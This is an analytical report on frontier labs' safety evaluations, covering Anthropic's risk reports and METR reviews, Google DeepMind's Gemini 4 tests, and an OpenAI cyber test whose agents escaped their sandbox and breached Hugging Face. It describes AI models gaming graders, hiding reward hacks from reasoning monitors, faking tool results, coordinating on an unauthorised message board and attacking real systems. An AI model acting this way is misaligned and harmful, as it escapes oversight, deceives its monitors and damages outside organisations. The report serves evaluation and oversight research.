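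The result depends heavily on the attacker's persistence. A fixed list of hostile instructions is easy to repeat on each new model, but developers can train against it. An adaptive attacker, usually another model, reads the agent's response after each failed attempt and rewrites the instruction. Evaluators can also run the same attack with and without the outer filters to see how much of the resistance comes from the model itself.

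Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63,

or 63%. Ten attempts would give the attacker about a 10% chance. To keep the risk over 100 attempts below 1%, a developer would need to bring the success rate of a single attempt down to about one in 10,000.

Real attempts are not independent. If the 1% average comes from a single vulnerable website among 100, on which the attack always works, then 100 attempts on a randomly chosen site still have only a 1% chance of any success. But an attacker who finds the vulnerable site will succeed every time. An adaptive attacker should also do better than the formula suggests, because it can learn from each failure. A useful report therefore includes the success rate after one attempt and after many, and whether the attacker could adapt.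 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 resists prompt injection about as well as Opus 5 or better. That is good news for customers who upgrade, but the comparison doesn't show how likely a determined attacker is to succeed.

### AI research tasks

Anthropic's recent system cards include short assessments of research ability by METR. Before the release of Mythos 5, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, including some based on research and development. Mythos 5 generally beat an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, but it still occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

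The tasks were too easy to put an upper limit on Mythos 5's ability. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate multi-week frontier research projects. It based this view partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

By September, METR's own tests had a smaller role. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1, its main evidence included the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, all from Anthropic. METR supplemented this with its own tests, run over ten business days. One of them, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, is a model-training contest that is easy to score and that METR also used for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. Another, Sunlight, asks the agent to carry out open-ended research and write a report, which is a closer test of the judgement a researcher needs. METR called the assessment preliminary.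 It gives outsiders an independent reading of evidence that came mostly from Anthropic.

### After Claude Opus 4.6 saturated the autonomy tests

The change began with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic published a long system card for the model, with sections on safeguards, honesty, agentic safety and alignment. But METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the model had saturated most of the automated tests of autonomy. Anthropic could no longer point to failures on small research tasks as evidence that Opus 4.6 was unable to automate research, so it instead asked employees who used the model.

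Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, and cited a staff survey as evidence. METR (2026) found this argument inadequate. It objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument considered only full automation, although AI could speed up research a great deal before it replaced anyone.

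The sample size is a problem even if everyone answers carefully. If 20 employees are surveyed and none says the model could replace a junior researcher, up to 14% of similar employees might still think it could, at 95% confidence. A small survey can easily miss these few people, whose answers are the most informative if they are the ones who have learned to use the model best.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. This evidence reasonably supports the conclusion, but some of it didn't exist when Anthropic was deciding whether to release the model, because nobody outside the company had used it yet.

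Productivity estimates have a different problem, which is that a large gain for each researcher may produce a much smaller gain in AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model to relate them. Better algorithms depend on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and computing power does not change, multiplying labour by L makes algorithms improve √L times as fast. In Anthropic's example, algorithms account for half of ordinary progress, so overall progress speeds up by a factor of

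(1 + √L) / 2.

If AI doubles researchers' effective labour, progress is only about 21% faster. AI would have to multiply labour by nine to double overall progress. Cotra estimates that the required multiple was roughly four to nine at the start and is perhaps ten now, because new ideas get harder to find. Cotra also notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

Putting 12 into the formula gives a speed-up of 2.2, which seems to strongly support the claim that progress has doubled, but the result is sensitive to the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. If labour had a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the same answer from staff would imply a speed-up of about 1.6, and a weight of 0.7 would imply about 3.3. Employees may also misjudge their own gain. So if a developer keeps asking the same questions, surveys and productivity estimates can help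 it notice a change from one model to the next, but they are weak evidence that a model is below a threshold.

Experts can draw on all of this evidence, including observations that no test records. Anthropic's researchers know best where their work gets stuck. But they also have a stake in the conclusion, and outsiders cannot repeat their reasoning the way they could repeat a test.

### Automated research in the August 2026 risk report

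Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) appeared on August 14 and covered its models as of July 15, including Mythos 5 and "Model 2", which Anthropic had no plans to release. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but was less sure of it because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

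The remaining evidence was about Anthropic's own work. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its production software. The company also said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The share of code is easy to count but a poor guide to speed, because researchers also choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. A LessWrong post on the report, *AI hallucinating misleading information*, adds that the models' capabilities were growing faster than before, but that the increase was still less than the doubling in the policy.

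The public version made the result look clearer than it was. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the published statement that AI had sped up research "but not yet by a factor of 2" with METR's account of the private report. In the private report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR is right about the wording, because a difference of 0.03 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any such estimate, and a reader who wants to know whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold at two needs to know how close the estimate was.

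### METR's review of the research section

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". The threshold appears to be the test for dramatic acceleration, which a company could meet long before AI could replace all its researchers.

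The two judgements are compatible, because research could be going twice as fast while the models still need people to direct them and remain unable to cause a catastrophe. The early warning matters because faster research could produce better models, which could speed up research again. If Anthropic had concluded that it had crossed the threshold, the policy would also have required it to get a full outside review of any heavily redacted risk report.

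METR's separate assessment of Anthropic in October supports the view that the company was close to the threshold or past it. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out that the judgment covered only well-specified tasks.

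*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the Opus 5.5 system card. Mowshowitz also notes that the public models alone could show a single jump with the Mythos models and an otherwise steady pace. The acceleration is clear only when the chart includes models Anthropic kept in-house.

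Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic was more cautious, stating in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's range extends from well below two to well above it, so it does not show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The policy compares current progress with a period before AI contributed much. If Claude was already speeding up research during METR's baseline period, a comparison with that period understates the total effect.

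The policy's criteria also include whether automation caused the acceleration. METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of it, but Anthropic redacted the reasons, so the public cannot check this judgment. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and it could disclose whether a finding depended on redacted evidence. Between August 12 and October 29, it saw internal training metrics and scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. It did not ask to test those models itself. This is much better evidence than a staff survey alone, since outsiders compared several kinds of internal records, but no other group can yet repeat the analysis.

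### METR's review of the misalignment section

In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It supports the rating with eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also considers it very unlikely that a model is severely misaligned across all situations without anyone having noticed, but only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if there were one. The low rating therefore depends heavily on there being no such model.

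Anthropic gives four reasons to believe that there is no hidden misalignment: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, the training process of the current models, and its alignment assessment. It rates hidden misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each of these grounds and "very unlikely" on all of them together. Combining the reasons is reasonable if they are independent, but they may not be, because models that recognise tests could make the assessments of both earlier and current models misleading. Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among the report's limitations. Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. When Anthropic checked its own cyber tests, it found cases in which Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation gained access to real systems.

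Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". They had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced wider access for outside evaluators working inside the company. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

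With this access, the reviewers could look for gaps in the report's reasoning and for unsupported claims. They could not search Anthropic's logs for misconduct that the company had missed, or test whether its monitoring would catch a model trying to hide something. The review of the research section drew on much better evidence, even though Anthropic redacted more of what METR wrote there.

Both reviews also came late. Under the policy, outside reviewers are asked to comment within 30 days when a full review applies, but METR published these two 67 and 83 days after the report. From July 15 to November 5 was 113 days, slightly longer than METR's latest estimate of the doubling time for time horizons. The public could learn from the reviews whether Anthropic had judged its July models well, but by then Anthropic's staff could already have been using stronger ones.

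### A 14-day wait before capabilities research

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced a delay during this period of internal use. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work to make its models more powerful. The company already had a review process before internal deployment. The wait gives staff more time to find problems before they use a new model to help build the next one.

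In ten business days with Mythos 5.1, or two calendar weeks, METR produced a preliminary assessment that relied mainly on information from Anthropic. Anthropic's 14-day wait could allow a similar check if the evaluators had access from the first day, but probably not a search for rare misconduct or a review like the one METR carried out between August and October. The wait's value will depend on what Anthropic tests during it and whether a bad result would make Anthropic extend it.

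## Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 4

Anthropic's most concrete tests stopped registering progress when its models were already close to the research threshold. Google DeepMind tries to get earlier notice by setting an alert below each of its critical thresholds, so that staff can prepare before a model reaches the threshold itself. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains the system. The current version, 3.1, dates from April 17. Google used the framework that autumn to assess Gemini 4 Argon, the first Gemini 4 model.

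### Critical levels and the alerts below them

Google calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. Each describes the minimum capabilities a model would need to raise the risk of severe harm if it had no safeguards.

| Area | Critical level |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
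| Cyber | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with the same result |
| Acceleration of AI research | Has been used to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
| Automation of AI research | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost |

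Two lower, "tracked" levels cover significant but not severe harm, one for weapons and the other for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the second when it can learn enough about its surroundings, and evade basic oversight well enough, that Google cannot rule out its "significantly undermining human control". Google then periodically reviews the risk from misalignment. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still treated misalignment as an exploratory category.

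Google uses "early warning evaluations" to measure how close a model is to these levels. Testers start from a specific threat and try to give the model a suitable scaffold and enough computing power to show what other people might build with it. The alert for a critical level can combine test scores with expert opinion. When a model triggers an alert, Google estimates how far the model still is from the critical level and plans a response, which usually means adding safeguards.

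The gap between the alert and the level has to cover any progress before the next assessment. Suppose a level corresponds to a time horizon of 100 hours, and a company runs its assessments every six months. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, between assessments. An alert at 50 hours would be too late, because a model with a 49-hour horizon would not trigger it, and its successor at the next assessment could have a horizon of about 155 hours. The alert would need to be at about 32 hours. Google can test more often or adjust its alerts if progress speeds up.

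Google can also raise an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if staff conclude that the model is still far from the critical level and that its risks are acceptable. This makes sense when a test turns out to be too easy. But outsiders can't tell whether Google is correcting for an easy test or reducing its safety margin unless it publishes the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change.

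Early warning is especially difficult for the acceleration level, because a model reaches it only after people have used the model to speed up progress. Google also puts no number on "substantially", whereas Anthropic's threshold is a doubling. Experts who agree on the size of the speed-up could therefore still disagree about whether Google has reached the level.

### Which models and uses need an assessment

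Google requires a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It fully assesses a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the added capability could undermine the case that the model's risks are acceptable. Google can make a small release to trusted testers without a full assessment if its internal reviewers accept the risk.

For the research and misalignment levels, Google also reviews "high-risk" internal uses, such as automating AI research or building the company's security infrastructure. It does not require these reviews for further development, so it could keep training a model that had reached a critical level, provided it secured the model adequately against theft. For the misuse levels, Google considers background checks and access limits enough to address the danger from its own staff.

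### Cyber ability

In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model on September 30 and presented it partly as a tool for cyber defence. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that it went first to selected defenders in Google's Fairwind Program, without the usual guardrails. Google said that Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide.

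Finding an important fault in real software is better evidence of practical ability than a high score on a practice exercise. But Google's critical level depends on how much the model would help an attacker, and finding a fault is only part of an attack. The discovery also doesn't show how many attempts the model needed or how much an expert guided it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has one chapter on what the model can do in cybersecurity, including outside tests, and another on whether Google's safeguards catch misuse and withstand attempts to bypass them. The distinction matters for the Fairwind release because, where Google removed the guardrails, it had to rely on vetting and monitoring the users.

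When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may also consider whether another company's public model is equally capable and less well protected. One more such model may add little danger, but each developer can point to the others, so the risk they all accept can rise over a series of releases that each seem to add little.

### Tests that tempt a model to sabotage

Google also tests whether Argon would interfere with the systems that monitor it. Such tests generally give an agent ordinary work in a setting where it has the opportunity and some reason to undermine safety monitoring, and evaluators then check what it did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Argon did not sabotage the monitoring in tests of this kind. In rare cases during training, it did try to game its grading.

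The sabotage result could strongly affect whether Google accepts the risk from a model that reaches the stealth level. Google can accept that risk if its safeguards are good enough, or if the model is "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. Good behaviour in the sabotage tests supports the second reason. But a model at the stealth level is good at working out its situation, so it is more likely to recognise a staged temptation and behave well for that reason, which makes the evidence weakest for the models where Google would most need it.

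For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's researchers had argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. That argument does not depend on the model behaving well, but it fails once a model is capable enough to cause such harm. The number of test runs also matters, because even 1,000 runs without sabotage would not rule out a rate of about one in 330.

### How much of its own research Google has automated

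A developer that tests for cyber ability has to worry that an attacker will get more out of the model than its testers did. This is less of a concern for AI research, because Google doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into it than Google does. Google therefore also uses its own rate of research progress as evidence. This has a clear advantage over a benchmark, because models cannot saturate a rate of progress.

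In the Argon report, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some parts of the work were becoming automated. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) gives the main evidence. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

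An index like this should reveal a large and lasting speed-up, but with a delay. Suppose ordinary progress adds 12 points a year and individual models usually land within three points of the trend. If progress doubled, a model released three months later would be only three points above the old trend, which looks like ordinary variation. After six months the gap would be six points, which is much harder to dismiss. Argon's above-trend score could therefore be an early sign of acceleration. Google's explanation may well be right, but to check it, an outsider would need to know how much computing power Google added and how large a gain it expected from that.

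Google's progress could also come to depend more on AI each year while the index stays steady. If new ideas are getting harder to find, human researchers alone would gradually slow down, and help from AI might be just enough to offset the slowdown. Google would still be right to report no acceleration.

The 88% figure is even easier to misread. If AI makes 12% of the changes unaided and people spend as long as before on the rest, the same staff can make 1 / 0.88, or about 1.14, times as many changes. If AI also halves the time people spend on the other changes, they can make 1 / 0.44, or about 2.3, times as many. The share that needs a person is 88% in both cases. (This assumes that all changes take equal effort, which they do not.)

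Neither case implies much faster AI progress. In the simple model Cotra uses, where labour and computing power matter equally, applying these gains to all research work would speed up overall progress by about 3% in the first case and 25% in the second. So it is quite plausible that AI writes most of Google's code while the company's progress has hardly accelerated.

The share of changes that need a person is a better warning of full automation, since it should fall towards zero as AI takes over. But a company-wide average could hide one team whose work AI had taken over completely, and Google's automation level can be read as applying to a single team. The figure also covers only code, and an AI that chose the experiments while people checked the programs might affect the pace of research more than one that wrote every program.

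### Kavukcuoglu's remarks on self-improvement

Less than seven weeks after the Argon report, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, made a much stronger claim about AI's role. In an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

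The two accounts can both be true. AI can contribute a great deal to each new model without speeding up the rate of improvement, which the index suggests has stayed steady. That rate may have changed since. On October 28 the independent tester Artificial Analysis scored a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, nine points above Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The two models were released four weeks apart, but they may have been developed at the same time, so the short gap is weak evidence of the pace of research.

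The report is the stronger evidence for the period it covers, since it rests on measurements, and an executive promoting new products has reason to emphasise how fast they are improving. But Kavukcuoglu also sees models and research that outsiders do not. If Kavukcuoglu meant that AI had substantially sped up progress, this would come very close to Google's own definition of its acceleration level. Updating the index with every model since Argon, including unreleased ones, would help check this. At Anthropic, the acceleration was clear only when unreleased models were included.

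### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

Google's most useful result for other evaluators came from a mistake. Developers often train a model by letting it attempt tasks and reinforcing whatever earns a high score. To discourage shortcuts, known as reward hacking, they can subtract points when a grader notices one. In one training run, Google accidentally applied this penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. The model could then avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by leaving them out of its reasoning.

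Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the Argon report's figures for a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise is in the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end of training for every 100 at the start.

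| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

There was more hacking than before, and about four times as much of it was silent. Someone who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, and someone who read the reasoning carefully would have found a small drop, from 89 hacks to 80.

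Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty no longer depended on the model's reasoning, and there the model kept mentioning its hacks at a roughly constant rate. This supports the idea that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run, but it is one comparison between small runs, and the effect could be much larger or smaller in a large model. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

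Evaluators can therefore treat an admission of cheating in an agent's reasoning as good evidence that it cheated, but the absence of one is only weak evidence of honesty. That evidence is even weaker if the developer has trained on the reasoning. Google did so by accident, so a stated policy against it is not enough, and someone has to check the training records. Evaluators also need a way to detect shortcuts from the agent's actions alone, which is how Google could count the shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention.

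This matters for Google's safeguards because Google names monitoring of a model's reasoning as a protection it might add at the stealth level. Cheng also points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro does better than any current model on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. The benchmark did not exist when Google released the model, so nobody knew this then. A clean transcript is less reassuring when a model can control its reasoning, though this ability does not show that the model hides anything.

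### From a late model card to a long report

The Argon report is more than 90 pages long, far more than Google published at some earlier launches. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. Critics quoted by Fortune (2025) said the omission broke commitments Google made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), its equivalent of a short system card, about three weeks after the model's launch. In it, Google promised a detailed technical report once per model family and regular reports on dangerous capabilities. Fortune reported that an AI governance expert called the card "meager". It also reported a worry that specialised versions of a model would get no results of their own, even though they can behave very differently. Google published the technical report, *Gemini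 2.5* (2025), on June 17. A month later, the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rated its detail on biological and chemical risks as moderate, compared with high for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus.

| Model | What Google published | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Short card, then a technical report | About three weeks and nearly three months after release |
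| Gemini 3 Pro | Fuller card and a separate safety framework report | Same month as release |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Card that refers readers to the previous model's card for its limitations and acceptable uses | August 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Card and a report of more than 90 pages | 13 days after the announcement |

The improvement began with Gemini 3 Pro. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) promised more essential information than earlier cards. Mowshowitz still objected that Google had not named its outside testers, so nobody could ask them to confirm Google's account. The Argon report has separate sections on outside testing for weapons, cyber and manipulation, and covers subjects that a short card would leave out, such as evaluation awareness and the assumptions behind Google's view of loss-of-control risks.

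The first outside users got Argon before Google published the report. Google's framework allows small releases to trusted users, and a report's date doesn't show when the tests took place. The lack of model cards for newer models is more serious. On November 23, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page had an entry for Argon but none for Gemini 4 Carbon or Gemini 4 Neon. Neon had come out five days earlier. Google may have tested both and judged that Argon's assessment still applied, but customers can't tell without a card.

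## The internal test at OpenAI that led to the Hugging Face breach

An internal test can directly harm people outside the company running it, as one did at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well two models could attack computer systems when agents running on them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI tested two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size that it did not plan to release. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model.

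### From the first signs to the disclosure

OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) together give the main dates.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | Responders trace a security alert to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
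| July 4–5 | Agents overload an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| July 7 | OpenAI restarts its cyber tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the test |
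| July 20–21 | OpenAI links its agents to the breach, tells Hugging Face and then the public |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and locked the agents out on July 13. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. OpenAI didn't discover that the agents were its own until July 20, 12 days after they had reached the internet and nine days after the break-in began.

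The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, copied four private code repositories, and obtained production credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models and datasets on its platform. The agents also misused a customer's application on the cloud service Modal and an account at another company that OpenAI does not name. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

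OpenAI could have stopped this much earlier. The message board let agents that were supposed to work alone share discoveries, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know the board's significance. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found, which also erased the board, and restarted the tests two days later. The repair did not change why the agents had looked for weaknesses, and they were back on the internet within about a day.

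The July 19 alert concerned OpenAI's own research systems, which the agents had gone on to attack. Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, from one of those systems.

### Two reports on the same agents

OpenAI published its technical report on August 26. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, describes what three outside researchers found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

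| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Spring to late July | June 26 to July 13, with almost all the data from July 7 onwards |
| Evidence | Its own systems, training records and logs | About 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine researchers |
| Why agents attacked Hugging Face | Mainly to find answers to the test | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked |
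| Tampering with transcripts | No attempt it observed changed the logs that graders and monitors see | About 7% of transcripts contain faked tool results, all in small trials |

The two reports agree that tasks with no solution were a major cause of the incident. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that could not finish a task honestly kept looking for another way, and the more reasoning OpenAI allowed them, the more likely they were to find the board.

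About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. A few refused, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called it "clearly unethical". But Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* notes that the outside researchers' search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that actually alerted one.

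The reports differ on why the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes agents looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task within hours of setting up the board, two days before the breach. The agents had concluded from the published description of ExploitGym that a scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, and they wanted to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check transcripts, so the agents could have just submitted the flags.

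OpenAI's shorter summary also describes this mistaken belief, so the two accounts differ less than the technical report alone suggests. The outside researchers' explanation is more convincing because it accounts for why agents that already had the answers kept going. It is also more worrying for evaluators, because a developer can keep answers away from an agent, but every test needs some way of scoring the result. An agent trying to fool the scorer has a reason to attack whatever system it thinks the scorer runs on.

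The disagreement about transcripts is harder to resolve. Wijk and colleagues found 96 transcripts in which an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. All the cases they found were obvious tests of the technique, and agents had to take visible steps to set it up. But OpenAI had supplied these transcripts as the record of what happened, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that no tampering reached the logs its monitors see. The outside researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so neither document addresses the conflict.

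### What OpenAI let the outside researchers examine

OpenAI set the dates and agreed to seven questions, including one it had requested. The researchers could not examine the training in which the behaviour developed, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the safeguards, or the company's response. They also could not run the research model, which OpenAI said it had withdrawn from its own researchers too. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty and cut some details of how the model was trained and used. The researchers said that, apart from the cuts marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

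They had planned to spend two days with about 285 selected transcripts, but OpenAI invited them back twice and, within those limits, supplied a much fuller set. They took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although it was one of the models under investigation. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. Their counts of messages and participants are probably sound, since they could check samples against the raw data, but what they reported about individual agents' intentions is less certain.

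The date limit leaves the largest gap. Between July 13 and 19, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and only OpenAI has published an account of that week. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer, argues that the public evidence does not rule out agents having set up lasting hidden copies of themselves there, though he doubts that they did. OpenAI says it removed the footholds it knew of and rebuilt the cluster, but nobody outside the company has reported checking this.

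### Why a realistic test can do harm

OpenAI switched off its usual filters for ExploitGym, as Anthropic does in its own cyber tests. The practice is sound, since the filters would not stop someone who had stolen the model or a user who had got round them. The agents also needed working tools, access to software packages and plenty of time. Removing any of these makes the test safer but risks understating the model's ability.

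After the incident, OpenAI built a new test of how readily models attack systems outside their task. Models did so less than a hundredth as often with the instructions and scaffold OpenAI uses for ChatGPT as without them. But a cyber test run that way would measure the product rather than the underlying model. Filters also block legitimate work. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models refused because the logs contained real attack code. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers.

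Scale adds to the danger. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in July. Suppose that only one agent in 10,000 would start an unauthorised message board. The chance that at least one of 20,000 independent agents would do so is

1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 0.86,

or 86%. After that the agents are no longer independent, because others can find the board and join in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. A developer that tested each agent alone would have missed this. The cooperation also spoiled ExploitGym as a measure of what a single agent can do, since agents reached goals together that they probably could not have reached separately.

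### Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own cyber tests. It began reading transcripts on July 23, stopped all its cyber tests the same day and published the results a week later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 runs led to unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems. The earliest of the six dated from April. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the access.

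That is about one run in 23,500. If Anthropic had checked 1,000 transcripts at random, it would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of the six.

The cause was different from OpenAI's. Anthropic had told Claude that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the environment, the machines were online. The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

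| Model | Runs | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Suspected that it was on the real internet, then persuaded itself otherwise |
| Internal research model | 1 | Recognised that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the models mostly did what they were asked while wrongly believing that the system was not real. This description fits the internal model best, but it fits Opus 4.7 poorly because that model continued in all four runs after working out that the system was real. Anthropic sees the newest model's decision to stop as part of a hopeful pattern, but acknowledges that three uncontrolled cases are too few to establish one.

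Anthropic now thinks clear instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the problem. It plans to monitor test transcripts continuously and check its suppliers' environments more rigorously, and it has discussed an independent review with METR.

### Pauses, isolation and halting at OpenAI

By July 25 OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by attempting tasks and receiving rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold.

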